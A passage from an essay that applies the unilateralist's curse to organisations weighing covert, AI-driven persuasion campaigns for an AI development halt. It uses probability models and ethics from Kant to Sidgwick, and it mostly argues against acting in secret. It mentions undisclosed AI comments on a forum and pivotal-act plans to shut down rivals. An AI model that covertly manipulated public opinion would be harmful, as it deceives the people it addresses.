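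The average value of 0.25, which seems to favour deciding alone when leaks do a lot of damage, applies to an organisation that is the only one able to act. If the fourteen others can also act, and all fifteen follow their own impressions, the average falls below 0.01, because nearly every bad campaign goes ahead along with the good ones. A vote among the fifteen is better than that if a leak does less than about 0.45 units of damage, even though half the plans leak.

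The example assumes that people leak at random, but someone who thinks a campaign is wrong has more reason to expose it. Suppose that only people with an unfavourable impression leak, and that each of them does so 10% of the time. The average leak rate is still 5% per person, but if the organisation consults four people, a bad campaign leaks 27% of the time and a good one 10%. So an organisation that fears leaks is partly afraid that someone will stop the campaign for a good reason.

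Shared errors make large consultations look worse, because each extra person adds less accuracy but can leak just as easily.

### When telling people is itself dangerous

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group may disagree about whether to disclose something, in which case nobody can consult widely without disclosing it.

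"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat could not ask his colleagues for advice without revealing the idea he had been worried about sharing.

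Asking others for advice about covert persuasion carries a similar risk if they had never considered it. Suppose only one organisation has thought of a campaign with V* = −1. If it describes the campaign to four others that could also run it, and each decides for itself, the probability that somebody runs it rises from 16% to 58% in the basic model. The asker should therefore get the others to agree to abide by the group's answer before describing the plan, though it may be hard to get anyone to agree before hearing what the plan is.

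### Imagining how the others would vote

An organisation that can't hold a vote could instead predict how one would go. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a norm under which an actor goes ahead only if it judges that a majority of those able to act would be in favour. If every actor predicted the others' views perfectly, this would work as well as a real vote without revealing the campaign.

Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people may overestimate how far others share their views, but expect the norm to help somewhat if the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic. How much it helps depends heavily on how far they realise this. If each organisation's guess at the group's average estimate lay halfway between its own estimate and the true average, imagining a vote would help exactly as much as a discussion in which everyone moved halfway to the average. If every organisation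 assumed that the others agreed with it, imagining a vote would not help.

An organisation that imagines how the others would vote can wrongly predict a majority in favour, even if it reasons correctly from what it knows. If each organisation's impression is right 75% of the time, and good and bad campaigns are equally common, an organisation with a favourable impression should expect each of the others to share it with a probability of 62.5%. The imagined vote helps only if the organisation has separate evidence of what the others think. It can avoid this problem by supposing that all the others have declined, which requires neither communication nor a prediction.

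An organisation can sometimes find evidence of what others think without asking them. The Zurich researchers, for example, could tell what ChangeMyView's moderators thought of undisclosed AI comments because the forum's rules banned them. The ten organisations may likewise have published codes of conduct or said publicly what they think of deceiving voters. An organisation that looks for such statements before imagining the vote will do better than one that relies only on its own sense of what reasonable people think.

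The result also depends on who takes part in the imaginary vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in the Vietnam War was. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the papers would have voted against a leak, but think many outsiders might have voted for it. Someone planning a covert campaign could also choose who votes, and would find it easy to leave out the people the campaign is meant to persuade.

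### A small panel, and who picks it

In the illustrative example, asking four discreet people raises accuracy from 75% to 90%, which is most of the gain a much larger vote could achieve. But the example assumes the four are as likely to object as anyone else. An organisation looking for people it can trust with the secret may well choose those who already sympathise with the plan.

Suppose the asker favours a bad campaign and needs at least two of its four advisers to agree. If each adviser approves of bad campaigns 25% of the time, the panel lets this one through 26% of the time. If the asker has picked sympathetic friends who each approve 50% of the time, the figure rises to 69%. Consulting those friends also leaves the asker more confident than if it had asked no one.

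Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, proposes judging a government secret by how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The same criteria are useful for judging a panel, because its size alone isn't enough. Four colleagues who hear an outline the night before the launch provide much less protection than two outsiders from different fields who see the whole plan while it can still change.

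Even with good panels, a bad campaign is still likely to be approved if each organisation has its own panel. If all ten organisations consult four neutral advisers each in secret, each group of five approves a bad campaign about 10% of the time, but there is a 66% chance that at least one group does. That is better than the 94% chance if the ten decide without advice, but the outcome now depends on the most optimistic panel instead of the most optimistic organisation. A single panel for all ten would bring the risk back to about 10%, but the organisations would have to agree on its members beforehand and accept a refusal as final.

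A shared panel could also make powerful organisations more powerful. Bostrom and colleagues raise this worry in their working paper, using the example of mafia bosses who form a cartel that any one of them could wreck. Society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Similarly, if the leaders of several AI companies learned to decide together in secret what the public should believe, the public might be safer if at least one member revealed what they were doing. This is another reason to include people who do not depend on the organisations and are free to object.

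### Asking in the abstract and voting in secret

The tenth organisation could avoid describing its plan by asking a general question, such as whether it would ever be right to use hidden AI persuasion to prevent a catastrophe. Coming from the owner of a persuasive AI, even that question may make people suspicious, and the answer is less useful. Suppose the others reply, correctly, that only three in ten such campaigns would do good. An organisation whose judgements are right 75% of the time, and which judges its own plan to be good, can still calculate a 56% chance that it is. If each of the ten acts on such a judgement, the general answer makes no difference to what they do, because the curse arises from their differing judgements of the particular case.

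It would be more useful to ask whether an organisation should ever run such a campaign without the others' agreement, however promising it looks. If the answer is no, that rules out the particular plan without anyone having to describe it.

Cryptography can hide how people vote. In one simple method, three members vote 1 for yes or 0 for no, and each splits its vote into three random digits. Only the last digit of any sum counts, so the first member might vote yes by splitting the 1 into 4, 9 and 8, which add up to 21. The second might also vote yes, with 3, 3 and 5, and the third might vote no, with 7, 1 and 2. Each member keeps one digit and gives one to each of the others, then adds up the three digits it holds and announces the last digit of the sum. If the announcements are 4, 3 and 5, they add up to 12, so two members voted yes. The digits a member receives do not reveal how either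 of the others voted.

This would let an employee vote against a campaign without fear of the boss. But somebody still has to draw up the list of voters and state the question, and everyone on the list reads it, so the chance that one of the fourteen voters leaks the plan is the same as before. The organisations could hold a ballot on the same questions every few months, so that a ballot wouldn't reveal that anyone had a plan, but then they would again get only general answers.

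A secret ballot also makes voters less accountable to the people their decision affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes John Stuart Mill's view that voting was a public duty to be performed in public view. Mill held that voters also answered to people without a vote, who in his day included women. He accepted secret ballots as a lesser evil where powerful people could coerce voters, which may apply to an employee voting on an employer's plan. But in a ballot on deceiving the public, the people without a vote are the campaign's audience, and secrecy would prevent them from knowing who had decided to deceive them.

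### Public rules and later judgement

People can also agree on a rule openly before anyone has a plan to hide. Bostrom and colleagues say in the working paper that there may be a moral reason to build institutions that make unilateralist situations less likely, and a public rule could be such an institution. If the ten organisations publicly agreed never to run covert campaigns, none of them would have to reveal anything, count the others or predict a vote.

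A rule that permits covert campaigns is much harder to announce than one that bans them. If the organisations declared that any of them might secretly steer public opinion in an emergency, readers would have reason to distrust every later message about AI, even when no campaign was running and even when the message came from an honest organisation that might never run one.

An emergency exception may also be hard to contain. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska considers the view that secrecy becomes permissible once a threat is serious enough. She argues that each unforeseen threat gives officials a reason to lower the threshold, until it no longer restrains them. One of her examples is a British government power to block the release of documents in exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner complained that requests for Cabinet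 minutes seemed certain to be treated as exceptional every time. People who expect AI to become steadily more dangerous would be under particular pressure to lower such a threshold.

Others could judge the campaign after it ends, when asking them can no longer give it away. The organisation could store a full record and promise to publish it. Mokrosinska, following David Owen, distinguishes between justifying an act and vindicating it. An act is justified if the actor has good reasons that it could have given in advance. An act without such reasons may still be vindicated if, all things considered, nobody has reason to regret it, but this does not make it right in retrospect. A later inquiry could therefore forgive the tenth organisation, or even thank it, without showing that it had been entitled to act.

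The prospect of an inquiry may not deter the most optimistic organisation, which most needs deterring, because it is also the most confident that it will be vindicated. Suppose that the possible harm and benefit are equal and that an organisation is 75% sure its campaign is good. A penalty for being wrong would stop it only if the organisation cared more than twice as much about the penalty as about the harm. If the chance of discovery were only 50%, it would have to care more than four times as much. The campaign might also have influenced the people judging it.

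### Holding back by default

Under the simplest rule, an organisation that can't safely ask anyone doesn't act. This requires no list of voters and works for any number of capable actors. But it also rules out every good campaign that nobody could discuss.

How much is lost by holding back depends on the stakes. In the illustrative example, an organisation that is the only one able to act gives up 0.25 units on average by always holding back. If a bad campaign does three times as much harm as a good one does good, deciding alone gains exactly nothing on average, so holding back loses nothing. Asking four others then gains about 0.24 units if leaks do no damage, but it becomes worse than holding back once a leak does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good campaign does good. Harm that large is quite possible if exposure would discredit honest warnings for years, and holding back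 is then the best of these choices.

### Secret from whom?

Being unable to ask anyone is a practical obstacle. It might also be a reason in itself not to run the campaign, depending on who it has to be hidden from.

A campaign may need to be secret from opponents because they would organise against it. This is common and often innocent. Police hide the date of a raid from the suspects, but they can still show their evidence to a judge. An organisation that needs this kind of secrecy has reason to choose its advisers carefully, but it should still have some.

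Secrecy from peers needs a separate reason. The tenth organisation might ask itself whether it would consult the other nine if they were certain to keep the secret. If it would, the obstacle is the risk of leaks, and its silence is not evidence for or against the campaign. If it still would not consult them, it is afraid they would say no, and the refusals it expects are evidence that the campaign would do harm. The Zurich researchers' silence towards the moderators looks more like the second case.

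Some covert persuasion works only on people who do not know about it. In such cases, the organisation could not ask the audience for consent even if every member could keep a secret. Philosophers have found this kind of secrecy the most troubling.

### Could the plan survive being known?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the principle behind it) is incompatible with being made public. If I have to hide my principle to avoid everyone's opposition, he reasoned, they would oppose it because it threatens them all with injustice. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it and the plan would fail.

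Failing Kant's test shows that a principle is wrong, but passing it does not show that the principle is right because, as Kant noted, someone with overwhelming power can often announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. He also suggested a positive test, under which principles that need publicity to succeed are in harmony with both justice and politics. An open campaign to halt AI development would have a good chance of passing this second test, since its purpose is to get people to know and accept its reasons.

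The principle behind a covert campaign seems to fail when made public. If the tenth organisation announced that it would secretly steer people's opinions whenever it thought the stakes were high enough, its audience would be on guard. But the same reasoning appears to condemn the police raid, since announcing "we will raid this house on Tuesday" would defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such a case to show that the result depends on how generally one words the principle. Announcing that "the police may make surprise raids on criminals" would not defeat the raids. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher David Luban on this difficulty and finds nothing in Kant that fixes the right level of generality.

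The tenth organisation could exploit this by describing its principle as "prevent catastrophes by effective means", which nobody would oppose. The encyclopedia takes a suggestion from Luban that makes this harder. A plan's failure under publicity is a sign of injustice only if the cause of the failure has a morally good basis. Suspects who hear about a raid will flee to avoid lawful arrest, which is no argument against the raid. An audience that learns of a covert campaign will resist because people do not want to be tricked, which is a good reason. If the only people who would resist were investors protecting their profits, the case for secrecy would be stronger, but it would be a case for secrecy from opponents.

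The philosopher Sissela Bok applied a similar test to lies. In the University of Arkansas' version for counsellors, *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a person considering a lie should first look for a truthful alternative and weigh the moral arguments on each side. Only then should they apply the "test of publicity", which asks how the public would react if it knew about the choice and the circumstances. This avoids much of the trouble over wording, because the public judges the actual case instead of a principle phrased by the liar. In *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, Bok also treats the harm as collective, since deceit burdens the whole community as well as the people deceived.

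Bok asks whether there is a truthful alternative before asking how the public would react. A covert campaigner has one, which is to argue openly, and that worked far better than hidden persuasion in the eight-week field experiment. An organisation that hides its purpose would therefore first need to show that openness had failed, or would fail.

### Can the public approve of secrecy?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes reconciling secrecy with publicity by having the public debate and approve the rule about what officials may hide, without learning what they hide under it. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, quotes his remark that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the case against it. Citizens may want policies that publicity would ruin, and Thompson thinks they might well consent to such policies if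 they had the chance.

An American agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if simply refusing to release it would reveal what it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this practice, known as a Glomar response, acceptable if people can openly discuss the legitimate grounds for such refusals and there are procedural checks. So being unable to ask people about a particular act need not count against it if the public has already given its views on acts of that kind.

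No such approval exists for covert persuasion of the public. The American law on covert action comes closest, but the legislators who wrote it forbade secret campaigns aimed at their own voters. That is some evidence that the audience would refuse, though it comes from representatives and concerns governments. A private organisation might hope for a different answer in an emergency.

Pozen develops a distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele between shallow secrets, where people know that someone is withholding something, and deep secrets, where they have no idea that there is anything to know. An employee can ask what happened at a meeting about her performance only if she knows the meeting took place. Scheppele concludes that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, because their targets can't protect themselves however vigilant they are. Pozen mentions the surprise birthday party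 as a benign exception, but the guest finds out within hours and is usually pleased.

A covert campaign is normally a deep secret, meaning that its audience doesn't know anything is being hidden. The secret is shallower for people who follow the news about influence operations, because they already know that some messages about AI have hidden sponsors. But knowing this doesn't help them much in deciding which message to question. An organisation could make its secret shallower still by labelling a message as sponsored and withholding only the sponsor's name. Readers could then discount the message or demand to know who had paid. A covert campaign usually denies them that freedom, and an organiser who refuses to grant it has to explain why the campaign depends on withholding it.

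### The case for secret morality

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought an action could be right even if we could not defend it in public. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produced. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he wrote that an action that would be wrong to do openly may be right "if it can be done with comparative secrecy". He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

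Sidgwick explains his reasoning by comparing lying with celibacy. Either would be disastrous if everyone practised it, but may be harmless if rare. Society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, because most people will want to marry anyway. But if it announced that useful lies were permissible, the general feeling against lying would weaken and lies would multiply. So a utilitarian might tell an occasional useful lie while supporting a public rule against lying.

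In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that any theory that judges actions by their consequences seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or advocate openly. One of their tenets, quoted in a critical blog post titled *Singer and the Noble Lie*, is that some acts are right only if "virtually no one" will get to know about them. If a secret campaign really would prevent human extinction and nobody would ever discover it, then to someone who fears an AI catastrophe, refusing to run it because the audience would object might look like valuing openness above everyone's life.

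Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the way colonial officials rule a population by principles they do not share with it. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines this kind of view more exactly, calling a moral theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. In a covert campaign, those people would be the voters, and the deception would work only if they rejected the principle that justified it. It is hard to treat voters as fellow decision-makers in a democracy while relying on a principle they have to reject.

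The defenders can reply that this describes the view without refuting it. In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to De Lazari-Radek and Singer, Brad Hooker explains how a theory that judges every act by its consequences leads to this view. Recommending, blaming and punishing are acts with their own consequences, so the best act may be one that it would be best to condemn. Hooker, who thinks moral rules should be fit for public acknowledgement, also notes that De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for broad transparency in ethics. They are defending exceptions, so the disagreement is partly about whether anyone can reliably identify a real one.

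People who openly defend secret morality may lose others' trust even if they never act on it. *Singer and the Noble Lie* raises the suspicion that Peter Singer recommends giving about 10% of one's income to charity because a more demanding figure, closer to what utilitarianism requires, would put people off. Even if the suspicion is unfair, Singer could hardly dispel it with a denial, since someone who believes in useful secrecy might deny it even if it were true. Organisations that warn about AI would face the same doubt if people learned that those organisations thought secret persuasion was sometimes right.

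Sidgwick's own reasoning also gives the ten organisations little support. He thought that a useful lie had to stay rare, and he allowed that in a society of enlightened utilitarians nobody could justify lying while admitting that others in the same position should not, because the liar would have no reason to believe that the others would act differently. The ten organisations are in much the same position, with the same goal and similar evidence. If the tenth has a good enough reason to campaign secretly, so does any other that reaches a favourable estimate, and none of them can make sure that it is the rare exception. Sidgwick's argument works better for someone who alone is able to act and who has independent reason to trust their own judgement.

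Secret morality would also damage the best remedies for the curse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adrian Piper argued that even enlightened utilitarians would struggle to coordinate if they knew that each would keep a promise only when the consequences favoured it. A shared panel or a majority vote would have the same problem. An organisation that accepted Sidgwick's conclusion could promise to respect a refusal, then decide that its campaign was an exception and go ahead. The other nine, knowing what it believed, would have little reason to rely on its promise or keep their own.

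## When, if ever, is it right to act without agreement?

Some people who acted alone, against nearly everyone's advice, turned out to be right. If the tenth organisation is also right, a rule that stops it from acting could lead to deaths.

### Would the principle have stopped Galileo?

Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity, because mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. In the working paper, they concede that under the principle, Galileo apparently should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves round the Sun, which they call embarrassing. The principle also seems to count against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers.

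Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the historical record may mislead us. Successes may have been rarer than failures but more dramatic, so people remember them better. Humanity may also have been lucky. Suppose a hundred people each make a bet with a 40% chance of success. If the bets are independent, the chance that most of them succeed is less than 2%. If they all depend on the same thing, the chance that they all succeed is 40%. Bostrom and colleagues think history's mavericks may in effect have shared a single bet on the benefits of science and innovation, and that bet succeeded.

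Bostrom and colleagues' other explanation is more favourable to acting alone. Past scholars may have deferred so heavily to authority that the curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. Removing the curse without reducing the deference would then have made things worse.

*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that people still face strong pressure not to act alone. They conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends and punish dissenters with anything from a withheld promotion to prison. The essay warns that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

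In the basic model, excessive caution could stop good campaigns from going ahead. With ten organisations, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of about 1.5. If fear of scandal had already made each organisation that cautious, and each then raised its threshold to about 3 to allow for the curse, the chance that a good campaign at V* = +1 goes ahead would fall from 97% to 21%.

But most of these pressures work only on people whose actions others can see. The Church could punish Galileo because he published. A funder can't withdraw support over a campaign it has never heard of. The tenth organisation would still have its conscience and its fear of exposure, but secrecy would protect it from much of the social pressure that the essay relies on.

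The essay's heroes also make poor models for a covert persuader. Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, gave their reasons openly. Ellsberg told the public what officials had hidden from it. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman did work in secret, but they were hiding from Nazis and slaveholders, and the people they rescued wanted their help. Counting the views of a wider group, which may avoid the wrong verdict on Ellsberg, also supports what Schindler and Tubman did, but it doesn't obviously support someone who plans to deceive that group.

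A commenter on the essay adds that Galileo and the Church had different values, so the curse may not apply to them. Another commenter proposes a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would leave Galileo free to develop and defend his theory. The tenth organisation could likewise keep arguing, without running a campaign, that secret persuasion would work.

### Armstrong's reply

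In his published response to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong accepts the mathematics but points out that society often benefits from individual overconfidence. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to catch any dangers. Most entrepreneurs overrate their own ideas, yet society gains from letting them try. In cases like these, other people can still stop a project that one person began out of optimism.

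The cases that worry Armstrong lack such protection. When manufacturers put lead in petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way to catch the damage. Scientists who did risky research on flu viruses relied on reviews designed for ordinary laboratory problems. There is also little data on extreme risks, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse.

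In 2016, Armstrong counted future AI among these cases. Covert AI persuasion is now subject to some regulation, at least in Europe, but regulators, journalists and rival campaigners can't correct mistakes in a campaign they don't know about. A hidden campaign therefore avoids the later checks that make overconfidence tolerable in other settings.

### If doing nothing means catastrophe

An organisation that expects human extinction may consider all this irrelevant. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. If doing nothing leads to extinction, even a campaign that will probably fail may seem worth running.

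In the example with fifteen actors, this belief lowers the action threshold, q. Suppose a good campaign's benefit is proportional to the risk of catastrophe, a bad campaign's harm is fixed, and the two are equal when the risk is 10%. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, q is 0.5. Someone who puts it at 90%, but agrees about everything else, expects nine times the benefit, so q is 0.1.

With the other assumptions unchanged, and everyone allowing for the curse, the results are:

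| Everyone's estimate of the risk | Action threshold (q) | A bad campaign goes ahead | A good campaign goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.17 | 72% | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 78% | 99% |

In the last row, good campaigns almost always happen, but so do most bad ones, even though nobody has reasoned badly. If the assumptions are true, the good campaigns are worth the harm from the bad ones. If a bad campaign does 1 unit of harm, the fifteen gain about 4.1 units per campaign considered, compared with nothing if they always hold back.

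They would do even better by voting. With q at 0.1, the best rule is to go ahead if at least seven of the fifteen approve. A good campaign then goes ahead 99.6% of the time and a bad one 6% of the time, for an average gain of about 4.5 units. High stakes are therefore a reason to require fewer approvals, but they justify acting without asking anyone only if asking is impossible or too dangerous.

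The assumption that a bad campaign does a fixed amount of harm is also doubtful. If the main danger is that exposure would discredit honest warnings, a bad campaign makes the catastrophe more likely, and its harm grows with the risk just as the benefit does. Someone who puts the risk at 90% rather than 10% would expect nine times the benefit and nine times the harm, so q would be back at 0.5. A high risk of catastrophe favours acting alone only if the organisation has little left to lose, for instance because honest warnings are already failing.

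People also disagree widely about the risk. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years "a reasonable number" and said on another occasion that the risk was more than 50%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

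This disagreement creates another version of the curse. Suppose fourteen of the fifteen actors have ruled out secret campaigns, while the fifteenth puts the risk at 90% and so has a q of 0.1. The others would have held back whatever they thought of this particular campaign, so the fifteenth learns nothing about it from their inaction. Even if its own impression is unfavourable, it gives the campaign a 25% chance of being good, well above its threshold. It therefore runs every campaign it considers, good or bad, and the actor with the highest estimate of the risk decides for everyone.

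Someone can be very confident that AI is dangerous without thinking that deception would help. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little, but rejects the view that involving the public is very dangerous. Yudkowsky observes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that killing puppies won't cure a child's cancer, however certain the diagnosis. He is arguing against violence, but desperation doesn't make secret persuasion more effective either.

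### When agreement protects the powerful

The ten organisations all want a halt, but in reality many of the actors capable of running a campaign would be AI companies that a halt might ruin. If these companies held most of the votes, they could reject every campaign for a halt, however good. Deferring to the majority would then strengthen a cartel, like the one Bostrom and colleagues imagine among mafia bosses, and an organisation that acted without the majority's agreement might benefit the public.

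However, the usual way to break a cartel is to tell the public what its members are doing. An organisation that campaigned in secret would take the decision away from the cartel without giving it to the public. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) grants that people have good reason to fear a secretive group with the money and technology to act on a very large scale without their input, because they can't tell whether the group will harm them. The tenth organisation would be such a group, whatever its motives.

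### Yudkowsky, Critch and pivotal acts

Yudkowsky bases his case for drastic action on the claim that "There are no pivotal weak acts". In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he extends his doubts about AI persuaders to every other method, arguing that any method weak enough to be safe would leave some other developer able to destroy the world.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that no weak act would be enough but draws the opposite conclusion, that if one actor can't safely change the world's course, no single actor should try. Critch considers a pivotal process safer and more practical, but doesn't predict that it will succeed.

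In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch mainly argues that an AI company's plan to shut down its rivals does harm before anyone acts. In Critch's account, the company has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, which makes outsiders distrust it and strains relations among its own staff. If it ever gains the power it wanted, its staff will feel pressure to use that power quickly. Employees who leave may also reveal the plan, and frightened rivals will then take more risks to get there first.

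Governments could react in a similar way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff in which rival states would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that US AI development could provoke extreme preventive action if adversaries felt sufficiently threatened by it, even if what they feared was technically impossible. They propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Both works concern military and strategic power, so they support Critch's point about fear but don't show how anyone would react to secret persuasion.

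Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Critch's second post that a distributed process can obscure the coercion it involves. He asked who would run Critch's network of electromagnetic pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

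Neither position gives covert persuasion much support. Yudkowsky thinks a halt must apply everywhere, because a superintelligence in one country could kill people in any other, so a secret campaign that won over a single parliament would not be enough. He also wants the major powers to convince one another that they are more afraid of superintelligence than of using force to prevent it. If other countries learned that a hidden campaign had produced one country's fear, they might doubt that the fear would last, or suspect a trick.

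On Critch's view, rivals who suspected a secret campaign to shut them down would have much the same reasons to race as rivals who feared losing their hardware. Yudkowsky's complaint about hidden coercion applies especially well to covert persuasion, because the campaign would produce a law backed by force while hiding who had worked for it.

The two still disagree about whether a process involving many institutions could be strong and fast enough. If it can't, the world may need something more drastic, but an organisation would still have to show that covert persuasion was drastic enough.

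### Does open persuasion escape the curse?

An organisation doesn't need anyone's permission to argue openly, so the curse can also affect open persuasion. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* imagines ten organisations that want to prevent the mistreatment of "digital minds", AI systems whose welfare may matter. Nine correctly conclude that they should avoid politicising the subject for now, but the tenth disagrees and politicises it.

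An open campaign does give its audience a chance to refuse. In the discussion of *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, one commenter suggested the printing press as an early technology that let individuals change the world alone. Another replied that writing achieves nothing unless readers agree with it. Suppose a campaign for a halt at V* = −1 does harm only if the public accepts its arguments. At least one of ten organisations launches it 82% of the time. If the public hears both sides and wrongly accepts the arguments 16% of the time, the same error rate as a single organisation, harm follows only 13% of the time. The chance to refuse doesn't help if the campaign does its damage merely by starting a political fight, as in the digital minds example.

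Critics can also respond quickly when persuasion is open. Soon after MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, a commenter objected in *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) that the campaign neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would be dangerous. Another commenter thought the advertisement was fine. That September, the news outlet Zeteo had published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) as the first of two essays. The second, a reply by the sceptic Paris Marx, was due the next day. Readers of a covert campaign's messages may also meet counterarguments, but they don't know whose interests to question.

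MIRI's chief executive said that "the public never agreed" to the risks of superintelligence. An organisation that campaigned secretly could hardly make the same complaint, because it too would be exposing the public to a risk it had not agreed to.

Open persuasion can influence policy. Yudkowsky told people who were proposing a national ban on new data centres that an AI in another country would be just as dangerous, and their proposal later included limits on chip exports. He thinks his words plausibly made a difference. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an instant bestseller, and a member of Congress held it up in the chamber, according to a post of the same name marking a year since its publication (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). None of this has produced a halt. But in the eight-week field experiment, hidden persuasion worked far less well than a single open conversation,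 so the shortcomings of open advocacy don't show that secrecy would do better.

Openness protects the audience only if other people have the means and time to answer. A company whose AI out-argued human experts could overwhelm a debate even if it acted under its own name. Critch's term "social sabotage" would cover this, because it doesn't require secrecy.

An organisation can also act alone by restraining itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one leading AI company announces that it has stopped research on more capable systems, then resumes training if others don't follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, likewise argues that people building something that might kill everyone should normally stop and tell others to stop. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott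 Alexander supports advocacy for a global pause but objects to focusing mainly on companies stopping alone. A pause could also be a mistake, perhaps because it lets a less careful rival take the lead. But a pause is public and reversible, which makes the curse less dangerous.

### What would have to be true?

The arguments for a secret campaign without agreement would be convincing if four conditions all held. Failure would have to do little harm compared with the benefit of success, even after counting the damage to honest warnings. The other organisations' objections would have to be weak evidence, perhaps because they had a financial interest in refusing or lacked some crucial fact. Hidden persuasion would have to be able to work in time when open persuasion could not. Finally, there would have to be few others in a position to act on the same reasoning, because otherwise the organisation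 would be just one of many that each thought itself the exception.

The condition about time may be harder to meet than it looks. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks there is a substantial chance that avoiding catastrophe will require a pause, or much slower development, within six to twelve months. Yet he advises people without technical skills to press AI companies for a slowdown, lobby California's government and, after a sufficiently serious incident, lobby the federal government. A short deadline also counts against a covert campaign that would need years to build support for a halt.

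An organisation would struggle to judge the other conditions without help. Nobody has measured how much an exposed campaign would damage an honest cause. The organisation can look for conflicts of interest among its critics, but it must also judge its own motives.

Suppose that none of the four conditions holds, and that each organisation wrongly believes in each of them 40% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, an organisation believes in all four only 2.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten organisations does is still 23%. If a single hopeful belief produces all four mistakes, that chance rises to 99%. A list of conditions therefore helps much more if the organisation tests each one separately, against evidence that doesn't depend on its enthusiasm for the campaign.

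Outsiders could supply some of that evidence without hearing about a plan. For example, they could judge whether open advocacy still has a chance, or how quickly past campaigns changed the law. But they couldn't say how many other organisations were about to make the same exception, because those organisations would be keeping their plans secret too.
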